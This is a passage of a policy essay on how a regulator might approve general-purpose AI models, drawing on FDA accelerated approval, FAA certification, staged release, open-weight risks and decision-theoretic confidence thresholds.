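While training continued, the agency would write the certification basis and the developer would plan a test for each requirement. After training, the developer would run the tests, and the agency would repeat a sample of them without revealing in advance which ones. If the model passed, the agency would issue a card stating how the developer could deploy it. A developer whose model failed a requirement could ask to release it in a more restricted setting where that requirement didn't apply.

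But Salvador does not list the requirements that would make up the certification basis. Salvador recommends that each one be specific and testable, and that together they be comprehensive enough to establish that a model is ready for release. The tests should rarely pass a bad model or fail a good one, but Salvador says the acceptable error rates "may be context dependent". The proposal therefore does not set R, the acceptable risk, or C, the required confidence.

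The FAA can limit the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001, but Salvador considers similar precision hardly reasonable for advanced AI, because there is too little experience of the harms and the models change too fast. Salvador calls writing a complete list of requirements perhaps the most threatening challenge for the proposal. Regulators might leave out a kind of harm that has never happened, or several weaknesses that are acceptable individually might combine into a serious one.

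The FAA's figure would not cover some of a regulator's main concerns about general-purpose AI models, such as people using them to cause harm on purpose. The FAA's analysis of outside events explicitly excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. An engineer can estimate how often a pump will break from how often similar pumps have broken, but past failure rates are a poorer guide to attacks, because an attacker who finds that one method doesn't work will try another.

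The FAA exempts emergency escape equipment from its probability limits because so many different events can lead to an evacuation that the agency has not been able to define suitable scenarios for analysing the equipment's failures. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. An AI regulator could similarly require, for example, that developers monitor for misuse and be able to withdraw a model quickly. It could check that these safeguards exist and work as described, but it would not know how much they reduce the risk.

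## Approving on incomplete evidence: conditional approval and staged release

A regulator that can withdraw a product quickly may be willing to approve it sooner, on weaker evidence. Under conditional approval, the regulator lets the company start selling the product, requires the company to supply the missing evidence, and keeps the power to withdraw the product. Drug regulators have done this for more than 30 years, leaving a long record of how often the missing evidence arrived and what it showed.

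### How accelerated approval works

The FDA created its accelerated approval pathway in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. To qualify, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition, and the FDA considers how severe and rare the condition is and whether patients have other treatments. The company shows an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, instead of on survival or quality of life. The surrogate has to be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit".

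After approval, the company runs a confirmatory trial to check whether patients really benefit. If they do, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't run it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* lowers the standard for only part of the evidence. It keeps the requirement for "substantial evidence", so the company still needs good evidence that its drug shrinks tumours, but it allows more doubt about whether shrinking them helps patients. If the FDA is 97% sure that a drug shrinks tumours and 70% sure that a drug that does so helps patients, it is about 68% sure that this one helps. A bigger trial of tumour size could raise that to at most 70%.

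FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) acknowledges that some patients will suffer side effects from drugs that turn out not to help them, and that smaller or shorter trials reveal less about rare and delayed harms. It says companies should not use the expedited pathway if a proper confirmatory trial would be infeasible.

The EU's conditional marketing authorisation and the US emergency use authorisation also let companies supply products on incomplete evidence, but they set different standards.

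| Route | Evidence needed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| US accelerated approval | Substantial evidence of an effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit | Until the FDA converts or withdraws it |
| EU conditional authorisation | Benefits outweigh risks on the data so far, and the company is likely to supply full data later | One year, renewable |
| US emergency authorisation | Reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, and that its benefits outweigh its risks | Until the FDA revokes it or the emergency declaration ends |

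The EU also requires that the drug meet an unmet medical need and that the benefit of having it immediately outweigh the risk from the missing data. Those data might be longer follow-up of patients in a trial that has already shown a benefit, and need not concern a surrogate endpoint.

Emergency authorisation has the weakest standard. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for some COVID-19 patients in hospital, then revoked the authorisation 11 weeks later when the evidence became unfavourable. The agency can ask for more than the legal minimum, and did so for COVID-19 vaccines. Besides the 50% efficacy minimum, it wanted at least half of trial participants to be followed for two months after their last dose. This seems sensible, because hundreds of millions of healthy people were going to take these vaccines.

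### What the confirmatory trials found

Cancer drugs account for many accelerated approvals. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) tracks all 167 cancer uses that the FDA approved this way from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024 the agency had converted 61% to regular approval and withdrawn 19%, and the other 20% were still pending. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years.

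The original evidence was often thin. Among the 133 uses with a final outcome, the median trial had 130 patients, and about two-thirds had no comparison group. Of the 31 withdrawals, 12 followed a lack of benefit, nine followed a lack of confirmatory data, and ten involved concerns about safety or effectiveness.

*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) gives a more recent count for approvals whose main trial had no comparison group. Of 161 such US approvals up to August 2025, the FDA had converted 71 to full approval and withdrawn 23, leaving 67 unresolved.

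Conversion doesn't always mean that patients live longer or feel better, because some confirmatory trials use surrogates too. POZ reports a study of 46 cancer uses approved from 2013 to 2017. The FDA converted 29 of them, but only 20 had shown longer survival or better quality of life after more than five years. So at least nine received regular approval without showing either.

The unresolved approvals may also do worse than the resolved ones. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials showing a high clinical benefit took a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the rest. A success rate calculated from the finished trials alone would probably be too optimistic.

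However, Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports that accelerated approval has brought drugs to patients about three years earlier. Someone with an advanced cancer may not live long enough to benefit from an effective drug if it is approved three years later.

### Aducanumab

The most disputed use of the pathway was for aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two identical trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. With the later data included, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial found no benefit.

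In November 2020 the FDA's advisers considered whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, through accelerated approval. It based the approval on a surrogate, the reduction of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency had not asked the advisers to consider amyloid as a basis for approval, and three of them resigned.

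Biogen had until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial of aducanumab. About 40% of patients on the high dose had shown swelling or small bleeds on brain scans, mostly without symptoms, compared with about 10% on placebo. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, kept the number of patients small by deciding in 2022 to pay for the drug only in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. The confirmatory trial had not finished, and nobody now expects to find out whether the drug worked.

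The FDA's choice of surrogate looks better in hindsight than it did in 2021. Lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, received accelerated approval in January 2023. Its confirmatory trial, which had already finished by then, found 27% slower decline, although doctors still argue about whether patients would notice the difference. The FDA converted it to full approval six months later. Aducanumab's confirmatory trial, by contrast, had not enrolled anyone when the FDA approved the drug. Even if amyloid was a reasonable surrogate, the FDA had accepted a very long wait for the evidence.

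### The 2022 reform

According to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, some companies had not enrolled a single patient in a confirmatory trial, or even finalised a trial plan, more than a year after approval. Congress changed the law in December 2022, and the FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. By the date of approval, it must specify the trial's conditions, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every 180 days, and the FDA publishes what they report.

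Starting the trial early matters because, as with devices, recruiting patients is harder after approval. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that Pazdur, then the FDA's cancer chief, would refuse accelerated approval without a trial under way, even for a drug that looked safe and effective. In Tibau and colleagues' data on drugs that the FDA eventually withdrew, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years if it wasn't. Those medians are rough because they come from only 31 withdrawals, but if 10,000 patients a year take an ineffective drug, the 3.5-year difference means about 35,000 more patients take it.

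The reform also sped up withdrawal. Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019, but the company fought its withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Under the new procedure, a company still gets notice, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment. An advisory committee meets if the company requests it and no committee has already advised on the withdrawal.

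Withdrawal can still take years, because the trial has to finish. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that the FDA withdrew one of the cancer drug Zepzelca's two approved uses on 30 September 2026. The withdrawal came more than six years after the original approval and followed a confirmatory trial that failed to show longer survival.

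### When a lower threshold is defensible

A regulator can defend approving a model on weaker evidence if few people face the risk at first, any harm would be visible, better evidence is on its way, and the regulator can reverse the approval.

Cancer drugs only partly meet the conditions of limited exposure and reversibility. RAPS's *Study: Certain cancer drugs saw widespread use before accelerated approval withdrawal* describes three drugs whose approvals the FDA withdrew after failed trials. Exposure was widespread, as more than a quarter of patients with the cancers studied had received one of these drugs instead of standard care. Reversal worked better. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports that use fell after negative confirmatory trials, even though doctors could still prescribe the drugs because they remained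 on sale for other uses.

Aircraft failures are easy to see, and approval to fly is easy to reverse. In January 2013, batteries on two Boeing 787s overheated within ten days of each other. The FAA grounded the American fleet, and regulators elsewhere followed. Only about 50 of the planes were in service, and none could carry passengers again until regulators accepted a fix that spring. Boeing had predicted that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the two incidents happened in the fleet's first 100,000. Regulators could therefore correct a badly wrong estimate before anyone died.

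An implanted device is much harder to recall. The FDA approved Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, in 2002, and ordered a further safety study in 2016 after thousands of complaints. Bayer stopped US sales at the end of 2018, so the study couldn't recruit as many women as planned. Women who already had the implant still needed surgery to have it removed.

Reports of harm can also be too poor to use. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of the summary reports that some manufacturers file instead of individual ones. In 57% of these reports, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use. In 11%, the manufacturer wrongly claimed that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted. A regulator that relies on incident reports has to check that they are complete.

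### Staged release of AI models

A developer that runs a general-purpose model on its own servers can meet the four conditions fairly well. It can start with selected users, widen access gradually, report serious incidents to the regulator, and shut the model off if something goes wrong. It can also log requests, which gives it a better view of misuse than a drug company has of side effects.

The size of each stage determines what the developer can learn from it. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 100,000 each month.

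| Users in the first month | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1 million | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | Virtually 100% |

A developer that went straight from 1,000 users to a billion would probably see nothing wrong and then cause about 10,000 cases in a month. An intermediate stage with a million users would reveal the problem after about ten cases.

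Staged release relies on early users behaving like later ones and on someone noticing any harm. Even with larger stages, a criminal is unlikely to pass the vetting for an early stage, and someone who loses money to a scam may never know that a model wrote the message.

Stages may also need to be longer. The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after a trial in which about 22,000 people received it. In April 2021 US officials paused its use after six reports of a rare clotting disorder in 6.8 million doses. At that rate, the trial had about a 2% chance of including even one case. Other harms take time to develop. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA withdrew two approved uses of the cancer drug Tazverik in June 2026, after a confirmatory trial found a safety problem.

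Someone might need many months to turn an AI model's advice into a weapon, and a security flaw in code that a model wrote might go unnoticed for years. A first month without reported harm is therefore very weak evidence that such harms won't occur. Before access widened, the regulator would need other evidence about them, such as tests of what the model can do.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 followed this pattern, although no regulator required it. Anthropic limited access to a small group of partners to give the software industry time to prepare for the model's hacking abilities (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). According to WaveSpeedAI, the partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.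 Anthropic monitored them for misuse but did not block their requests (summary, *Project Glasswing*).

By the day of the announcement, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, so Anthropic knew about the main danger before the partners started. The restricted period gave the partners time to repair the software. Unlike a drug trial, which doesn't make the drug safer, this period reduced the danger, because each flaw the partners fixed left one fewer for later users of similar models to attack.

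The trial could reveal much less about misuse. The partners were established organisations with good reasons not to misuse the model, and they worked without the blocks that a public version would need. The trial therefore could not show how often those blocks would fail against determined criminals or frustrate honest users. InfoQ (2026) also notes that some commentators suspected the restriction was marketing, which outsiders could not easily rule out because they couldn't try the model.

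MeriTalk adds that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was working with Anthropic on testing before any wider release. Anthropic planned to apply what it learned to later models and did not intend to release Mythos Preview itself to everyone. In September it released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, to vetted organisations. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Mythos Preview remained restricted to the Glasswing partners.

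Anthropic therefore widened access to a class of models rather than to the specific model it had first tested, as if a company had tested one drug in hospitals and then sold a similar one. The evidence applied to the other models only to the extent that they resembled the first. Exposure was limited and Anthropic could have shut the model off at any time, but no law required the company to collect particular evidence, and nobody outside it had set a standard for the next stage.

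### Why open weights are different

Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can later stop offering the download, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded. Withdrawing approval can therefore stop only future downloads from official sources, and another website can supply the same file.

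Harm is also harder to see, because the developer doesn't see what people ask a model running on their own computers. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and testing it with those safeguards in place doesn't show how dangerous it would be once they are removed.

Limiting downloads to selected users may not keep a model's weights from spreading. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly. Weights kept on a company's servers can also leak or be stolen, so a regulator's ability to reverse an approval depends on the company's security.

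Developers can release weights in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2 over nine months, from the smallest to the largest, and watched for misuse in between. This limited the damage a mistake could do at each step, but OpenAI could not have taken back a version that proved harmful. A developer could also run a model on its own servers first and publish the weights later. Before allowing the weights to be published, though, the regulator would need as much confidence as it requires for permanent approval, with tests on versions whose safeguards have been removed.

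Publishing weights can still be acceptable. Researchers and small companies benefit from them, and a weak model may be harmless even without safeguards. But a regulator can't justify approving a risky model early by promising to withdraw it later.

### When conditional approval becomes permanent

Critics argue that conditional approval tends to become permanent. Once patients rely on a product and the company earns money from it, withdrawing it is harder for the regulator than refusing it would have been.

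This can happen even outside the accelerated pathway, as it did with Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that some FDA experts opposed its approval in 2021, partly because safety data were limited. The agency approved it and ordered a safety study of 300 patients. Four years later, the manufacturer had enrolled 21. The FDA has since identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused, and in April 2026 it proposed withdrawing the approval.

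Hilzenrath found hundreds of required studies behind schedule. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes a more reassuring study, which found that companies had completed their required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs. Both findings can be true if companies usually finish their studies, but late. Delay is still a serious problem when a study is meant to find out whether a drug damages the liver.

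A regulator can make approval expire automatically, so that the company has to make a case for renewal and the regulator doesn't have to build one for withdrawal. The EU's conditional authorisations for drugs last one year, but regulators can keep renewing them. Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received a conditional authorisation in 2014. Two later trials missed their main goals, and the EU did not end the authorisation until 2025. An expiry date helps only if the regulator also states in advance which results would justify renewal.

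Letting an approval expire can also do harm. If a trial is late for innocent reasons, patients could lose a drug that works. Hospitals and businesses may have built their software around an AI model, so a sudden shutdown could be harmful too. A regulator could reduce this problem by returning the model to the previous stage of access. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two hosted models in June 2026, which shows that it can interrupt access to such models.

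A further difficulty is that developers replace AI models quickly. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.1 in about five months. If conditional approvals had a one-year limit, a developer might retire each model before its evidence was due, then get a new conditional approval for the successor. The public would always be using a model approved on incomplete evidence, even though no single approval had become permanent. To prevent this, the regulator could refuse to approve the successor until the developer supplies the evidence required for the earlier model.

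## Setting the confidence level from the cost of each mistake

A regulator that approves products early on weak evidence accepts more false approvals to avoid some false rejections. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each mistake does, but most approval thresholds don't reflect those harms. Drug trials, for instance, usually use the same 2.5% error rate for mild illnesses as for fatal ones. A regulator can use decision theory to calculate the confidence level from these harms.

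### The cost-ratio rule

Let p be the probability that a product is acceptably safe, given all the evidence so far. A false approval costs A and a false rejection costs B, each compared with making the right decision. On average, the two choices cost

> approving: (1 − p) × A
>
> refusing: p × B

Approving is better when its average cost is lower, which rearranges to

> p > A / (A + B)

If a false approval is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the regulator should approve once it is more than 90% sure. If a false approval is 999 times as bad, the regulator should be more than 99.9% sure, and if the two mistakes are equally bad, more than 50% is enough. The regulator's confidence is its probability that the claim is true, so it depends on a prior.

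The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how a regulator weighs the two mistakes from the probability it requires. A regulator that insists on a 97.5% probability that a drug works is treating approval of a useless drug as 39 times as bad as rejection of a good one. That might be right for a mild painkiller, but it's hard to defend for a drug that treats a disease that kills most patients within a year. The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials allows for this reasoning, since one of its options is to choose the success criterion that minimises the expected loss from both mistakes.

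### When to wait for another test

The regulator can also postpone the decision and ask for more evidence. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out when a doctor should order a test before deciding whether to treat. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above a higher one, and test only if it is between the two.

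Suppose approving an unsafe model would cost 90, refusing a safe one would cost 10, and the regulator is 80% sure that a model is safe. Approving it would cost 18 on average and refusing it would cost 8, so without more evidence the regulator should refuse. Now suppose there is a test that 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones would pass. If the model passed, the regulator would be 97% sure it was safe and should approve it. If it failed, the regulator would be 31% sure and should refuse. Using the test lowers the average cost from 8 to 2.6, so it is worth running if it costs less than 5.4.

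Now suppose each month of delay to a safe model causes a loss of 1. The delay matters only if the model is safe and passes the test, which happens 72% of the time, so the average loss is 0.72 per month. The test is therefore worth waiting for if it takes less than seven and a half months. If it takes two months, the regulator should run it when between about 56% and 97% sure that the model is safe. With a test this quick available, the regulator should be about 97% sure before approving the model without testing, up from 90% when there was no test.

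A test that couldn't change the regulator's decision has no value for this purpose, even if scientists would learn a lot from it. Clinical trials can apply the same logic repeatedly, stopping once more data would not be worth the wait. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes how to calculate the best stopping rule by working backwards from the end of the trial, and cites a trial that stopped at 633 patients instead of 1,800.

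Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, simulates a similar problem for AI far more capable than people. The decision-maker knows only that the system's chance of causing a catastrophe is somewhere from 1% to 99%, and runs a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, rather than on a fixed date. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing to let the results change their decision.

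### Error rates for 25 diseases

Applying the rule to drugs requires numbers for A and B. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) estimates them for 25 leading causes of death in the United States, measuring harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). It sets the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment. It sets the harm of rejecting an effective drug at the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and disability among people who have it. It gives each drug a 50% prior probability of working.

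They also counted the cost of the trial. Patients in a trial of a useless drug suffer side effects without benefit. If the drug works, a larger trial delays it for everyone else, and they assumed that each additional patient per group adds 0.004% of the total cost of rejecting the drug. They then used a computer to find the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected cost. The last column below applies the cost-ratio rule to their figures.

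| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best error rate | Required probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 12.5% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 37% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 58% |

The best error rate was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for the other five, which included diabetes and breast cancer. Prostate cancer scores low on severity because treatments exist and many people live with it for years.

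The low required probabilities apply to a drug that only just passes. Most drugs that work would pass by a wider margin. Of all the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed, 78% would work, compared with about 99% of the prostate cancer drugs.

The published version by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) gives ranges instead of single figures. The best error rate is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, so the conclusion hardly changes.

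A more serious problem with the 2015 model is that it counts the full severity of the disease as the harm from rejecting an effective drug, as if the drug would have cured everyone. Real pancreatic cancer drugs often add weeks or months of life. If a drug would remove only a tenth of the harm, the same formulas give a best error rate below 4%, not far from the usual 2.5%. The best error rate also depends heavily on the prior probability that the drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising this prior from 50% to 60% takes the best error rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%, which makes a useless drug more likely to pass than fail.

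Zeldes (2019) argued against a lower standard for desperate patients in *NCHR Testimony on Olaparib for the Treatment of Germline BRCA-Mutated Pancreatic Cancer*, telling FDA advisers that new drugs for the disease still had to be proven safe and effective, with a clear benefit. The advisers voted 7 to 5 for olaparib (Lynparza), and the FDA approved it even though the trial had not shown longer survival, according to Endpoints News' *Despite questionable PARP data, FDA stamps quick OK on Lynparza*. As with accelerated approval, the FDA relaxed its requirement for the kind of benefit shown but did not allow a higher error rate.

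### Letting patients set the costs

In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) weighed each mistake by patients' preferences instead of disease statistics. They surveyed people with heart failure, who chose between imaginary devices with different benefits and risks. From these choices, they estimated how much patients would lose if the FDA approved a useless device or rejected a good one.

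Their main example is a device that would give patients an extra year of life, but with marked limits on physical activity. It would also raise the rate of death within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and the rate of complications by 10 points. Patients' answers implied that a false approval was about 3.5 times as bad as a false rejection, so under the cost-ratio rule the regulator should be 78% sure before approving the device. For a trial with 600 patients per group and a 50% prior, the best error rate was 3.2%.

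This is close to the conventional 2.5%, but the best error rate depends on the device and the patients. If the device raised complications by only 5 points, the best rate would be 7.7%. At 15 points, patients wouldn't want the device even if it worked. Among the patients most willing to take risks, many of whom had already had a heart device, the best rate for the original device was 9.4%. The most cautious patients would have preferred the FDA to reject it without a trial.

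Device makers and the FDA paid for the study, and some of its authors worked for them. The method still improves on a fixed convention, because critics can see which assumptions led to the answer. If the FDA sides with the bold patients, the cautious ones need not lose anything, since they can decline the device.

### A hypothetical AI model

Nobody has comparable figures for general-purpose AI models, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model is either safe, with no chance of causing a catastrophe, or unsafe, with a 1% chance. Either way, releasing it brings a benefit B. If a catastrophe costs K, approving an unsafe model has a net cost of A = 1% × K − B, and the rule becomes

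> p > 1 − B / (1% × K)

| Benefit of release | Catastrophe costs $1 trillion | Catastrophe costs $10 trillion | Catastrophe costs $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| $5 billion | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| $20 billion | Approve regardless | 80% | 98% |

Reasonable people could disagree about every input, and the answer ranges from approving without any evidence to demanding near certainty. If an unsafe model had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 1%, every answer would move one column to the left. For a model that started at even odds of being safe, passing the 299-request test described earlier raised that probability to 94%, which would be enough in four of these nine cases.

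The benefit should include only what the model adds to existing models, and only for as long as a refusal would delay it. If a model would bring $20 billion over a year but a refusal would delay it by three months, B is $5 billion. With a $10 trillion catastrophe, the required probability rises from 80% to 95%. A developer that can fix its model and resubmit it quickly therefore has a weaker case for immediate approval.

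### Where the rule strains

Each tenfold increase in the harm from a catastrophe cuts the permitted doubt to a tenth, and the rule sets no minimum for that doubt. If human extinction counts as the loss of every future generation, A could be so large that no model would pass. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* objects that we can't predict effects so far ahead and that we give them little weight in other decisions, such as housing policy or whether to go to war.

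Bostrom counts only people alive today and gets almost the opposite answer. In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it cures ageing. Building it immediately then raises average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. That doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable, because, as Bostrom notes, few people would bet their life on a coin flip to double their remaining years. In his more detailed calculations, a delay is often better. But the choice of whether to count future people can change the tolerable risk from almost none to almost any level, and more testing won't settle whether to count them.

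The rule also does not account for consent, because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A patient with pancreatic cancer can refuse a drug, and the patient who takes it gets both the possible benefit and the risk. If someone uses an AI model to make a weapon, many of the victims may never have used the model or benefited from it. A regulator could cap the risk to bystanders first and apply the cost ratio only to products that meet the cap. The cap would also limit how much risk to bystanders a large benefit could justify.

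A regulator can also make many mistakes at once. Suppose it approves 100 models and is 99% sure that each is safe. If its mistakes are independent, it should expect about one unsafe model. If it approved all 100 on the same test, there could instead be a 1% chance that the test is flawed and all of them are unsafe. The expected number of unsafe models is the same, but hospitals, banks and power companies might then fail at the same time, with no backup. The harm from a false approval therefore depends partly on which other models the regulator has approved on the same evidence.

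Even if people agree on how bad each mistake would be, they may disagree on how likely the model is to be safe. With a 90% threshold, a developer who starts out 95% sure that its model is safe would approve it without a test, while a critic who starts at 50% would ask for strong evidence. A test strict enough for the most pessimistic plausible prior would settle this, but someone has to choose that prior, and the choice determines who loses from the disagreement.

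The basic rule also treats approval and refusal as equally final. A regulator can reverse a refusal next month, but it can't reverse the release of open weights. If it approves the release now, it gives up the chance to act on what it learns later, so the value of that chance should count against approval.

### The cost of delay

Critics of preapproval think regulators badly underestimate B. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to Hassett's comparison with drugs with the example of the heart drug propranolol. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years more to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The article cites estimates that delays to this and similar drugs caused thousands of deaths a year, and that FDA delays overall caused tens of thousands per decade.

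Those numbers could be right for drugs that clearly save lives, but the article doesn't explain how anyone calculated them. They also leave out the harm that caution prevents. The FDA's caution kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s, while the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. And approving a drug sooner doesn't always save lives. *FDA Should Reassess Postmarket Trials for Cancer Drugs Approved via Accelerated Pathway* (Brennan, 2019) describes a study of 93 cancer uses with accelerated approval, in which only a fifth of the confirmatory trials had shown longer survival.

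The article adds that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, whereas AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. Research and trials take up most of the drug's time, rather than the FDA's review, although many of the trials are run to meet approval rules. The comparison still makes a fair point about AI, because a six-month review would take up about half the life of a model that its developer replaces after a year.

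Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues that foreign companies would keep releasing models that Americans could download. Those releases would reduce the marginal risk of a domestic model, and so lower A. Castro also warns that officials could delay a company's models for political reasons. The cost-ratio rule can't prevent such delays, but a published threshold would make them easier to spot.

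People who favour precaution reply that society can recover from a delay in benefits but might not recover from a catastrophe. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is to do this by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

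Bostrom answers that about 170,000 people die every day, many of whom superintelligence might have saved. But waiting can be better under the same assumptions. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5% of them die each year. If launching now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, existing people benefit from another year of safety work that cuts the risk below about 18%. For most of the risks and rates of progress that Bostrom considers, the best delay is less than ten years. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for acceleration abhorrent and fears being killed by AI before turning 65.

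Much of this disagreement is therefore about how quickly safety research would reduce the risk during a delay. A delay in which nobody learns anything has only downsides. If future generations count as well, a much smaller reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a delay.

But for most approval decisions, 170,000 deaths a day is the wrong figure for B. Delaying one model by a month probably wouldn't delay a cure for ageing by a month, especially if doctors and scientists can keep using the previous model.

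### Visible and invisible mistakes

The regulator's own incentives may also distort the ratio. When an approved drug kills people, their families can often name the drug, journalists can investigate and Congress can hold hearings, as it did over rosiglitazone. Critics call the deaths caused by late approval the "invisible graveyard", because the families of patients who died waiting for a good drug usually don't learn that it could have saved them.

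Suppose a false approval does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, but officials notice only a tenth of the harm from false rejections. They will act as if the ratio were 90 to 1 and demand 98.9% confidence before approving a model, instead of 90%. Even brave, careful officials can do this, because most of the complaints they hear will be about harmful products.

People harmed by false rejections can sometimes make themselves visible. In 1988, more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand access to experimental treatments, and four years later the agency created accelerated approval.

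With AI, the bias could instead be toward approval. A company whose model is stuck in review knows what it is losing and can afford lobbyists, while many victims of misuse can't tell that a model was involved. A large attack would be visible, but until one happened, officials might mostly hear from developers complaining about delay.

Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that an advisory board of patients, doctors, companies and officials could estimate the cost of each mistake, while the FDA kept the final decision. An AI regulator could set up a similar board that includes people who might be harmed by models they don't use. The regulator should publish the costs before it reviews any particular model, when nobody yet knows which ratio between them would get that model approved.

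## Stating a threshold for a model with open-ended capabilities

A regulator that has worked out how confident to be must also specify the claim it needs to be confident in. A drug company can write such a claim fairly easily because it sells one molecule for a particular disease. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything people will do with it, or everything it will be able to do once they connect it to other software. The regulator therefore has to choose a quantity to limit, and then narrow the claim until somebody can test it.

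### What approval takes for granted

Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions that make drug approval workable. The regulator can identify the product and the firms that make it, scientists know how to measure the main risks, and outsiders can see when a firm is developing or testing a drug. General-purpose models meet some of these conditions better than others.

Unlike a drug molecule, a model may change after approval. A customer can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or build a scaffold around it, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. Either change can make the model more dangerous. Requiring approval for every change would force thousands of companies that customise models to wait, but if no change needed approval, the approved version might soon be one that nobody uses.

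Evidence is also harder to pool. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but reports from a thousand customised versions of a model may reveal little about any one version.

Measuring the risks is harder still. Doctors have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, so they know which tests detect it and how it usually progresses. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet assign probabilities to the known harms from AI, and they expect other harms that nobody has imagined. They compare AI testing to the bank stress tests conducted before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

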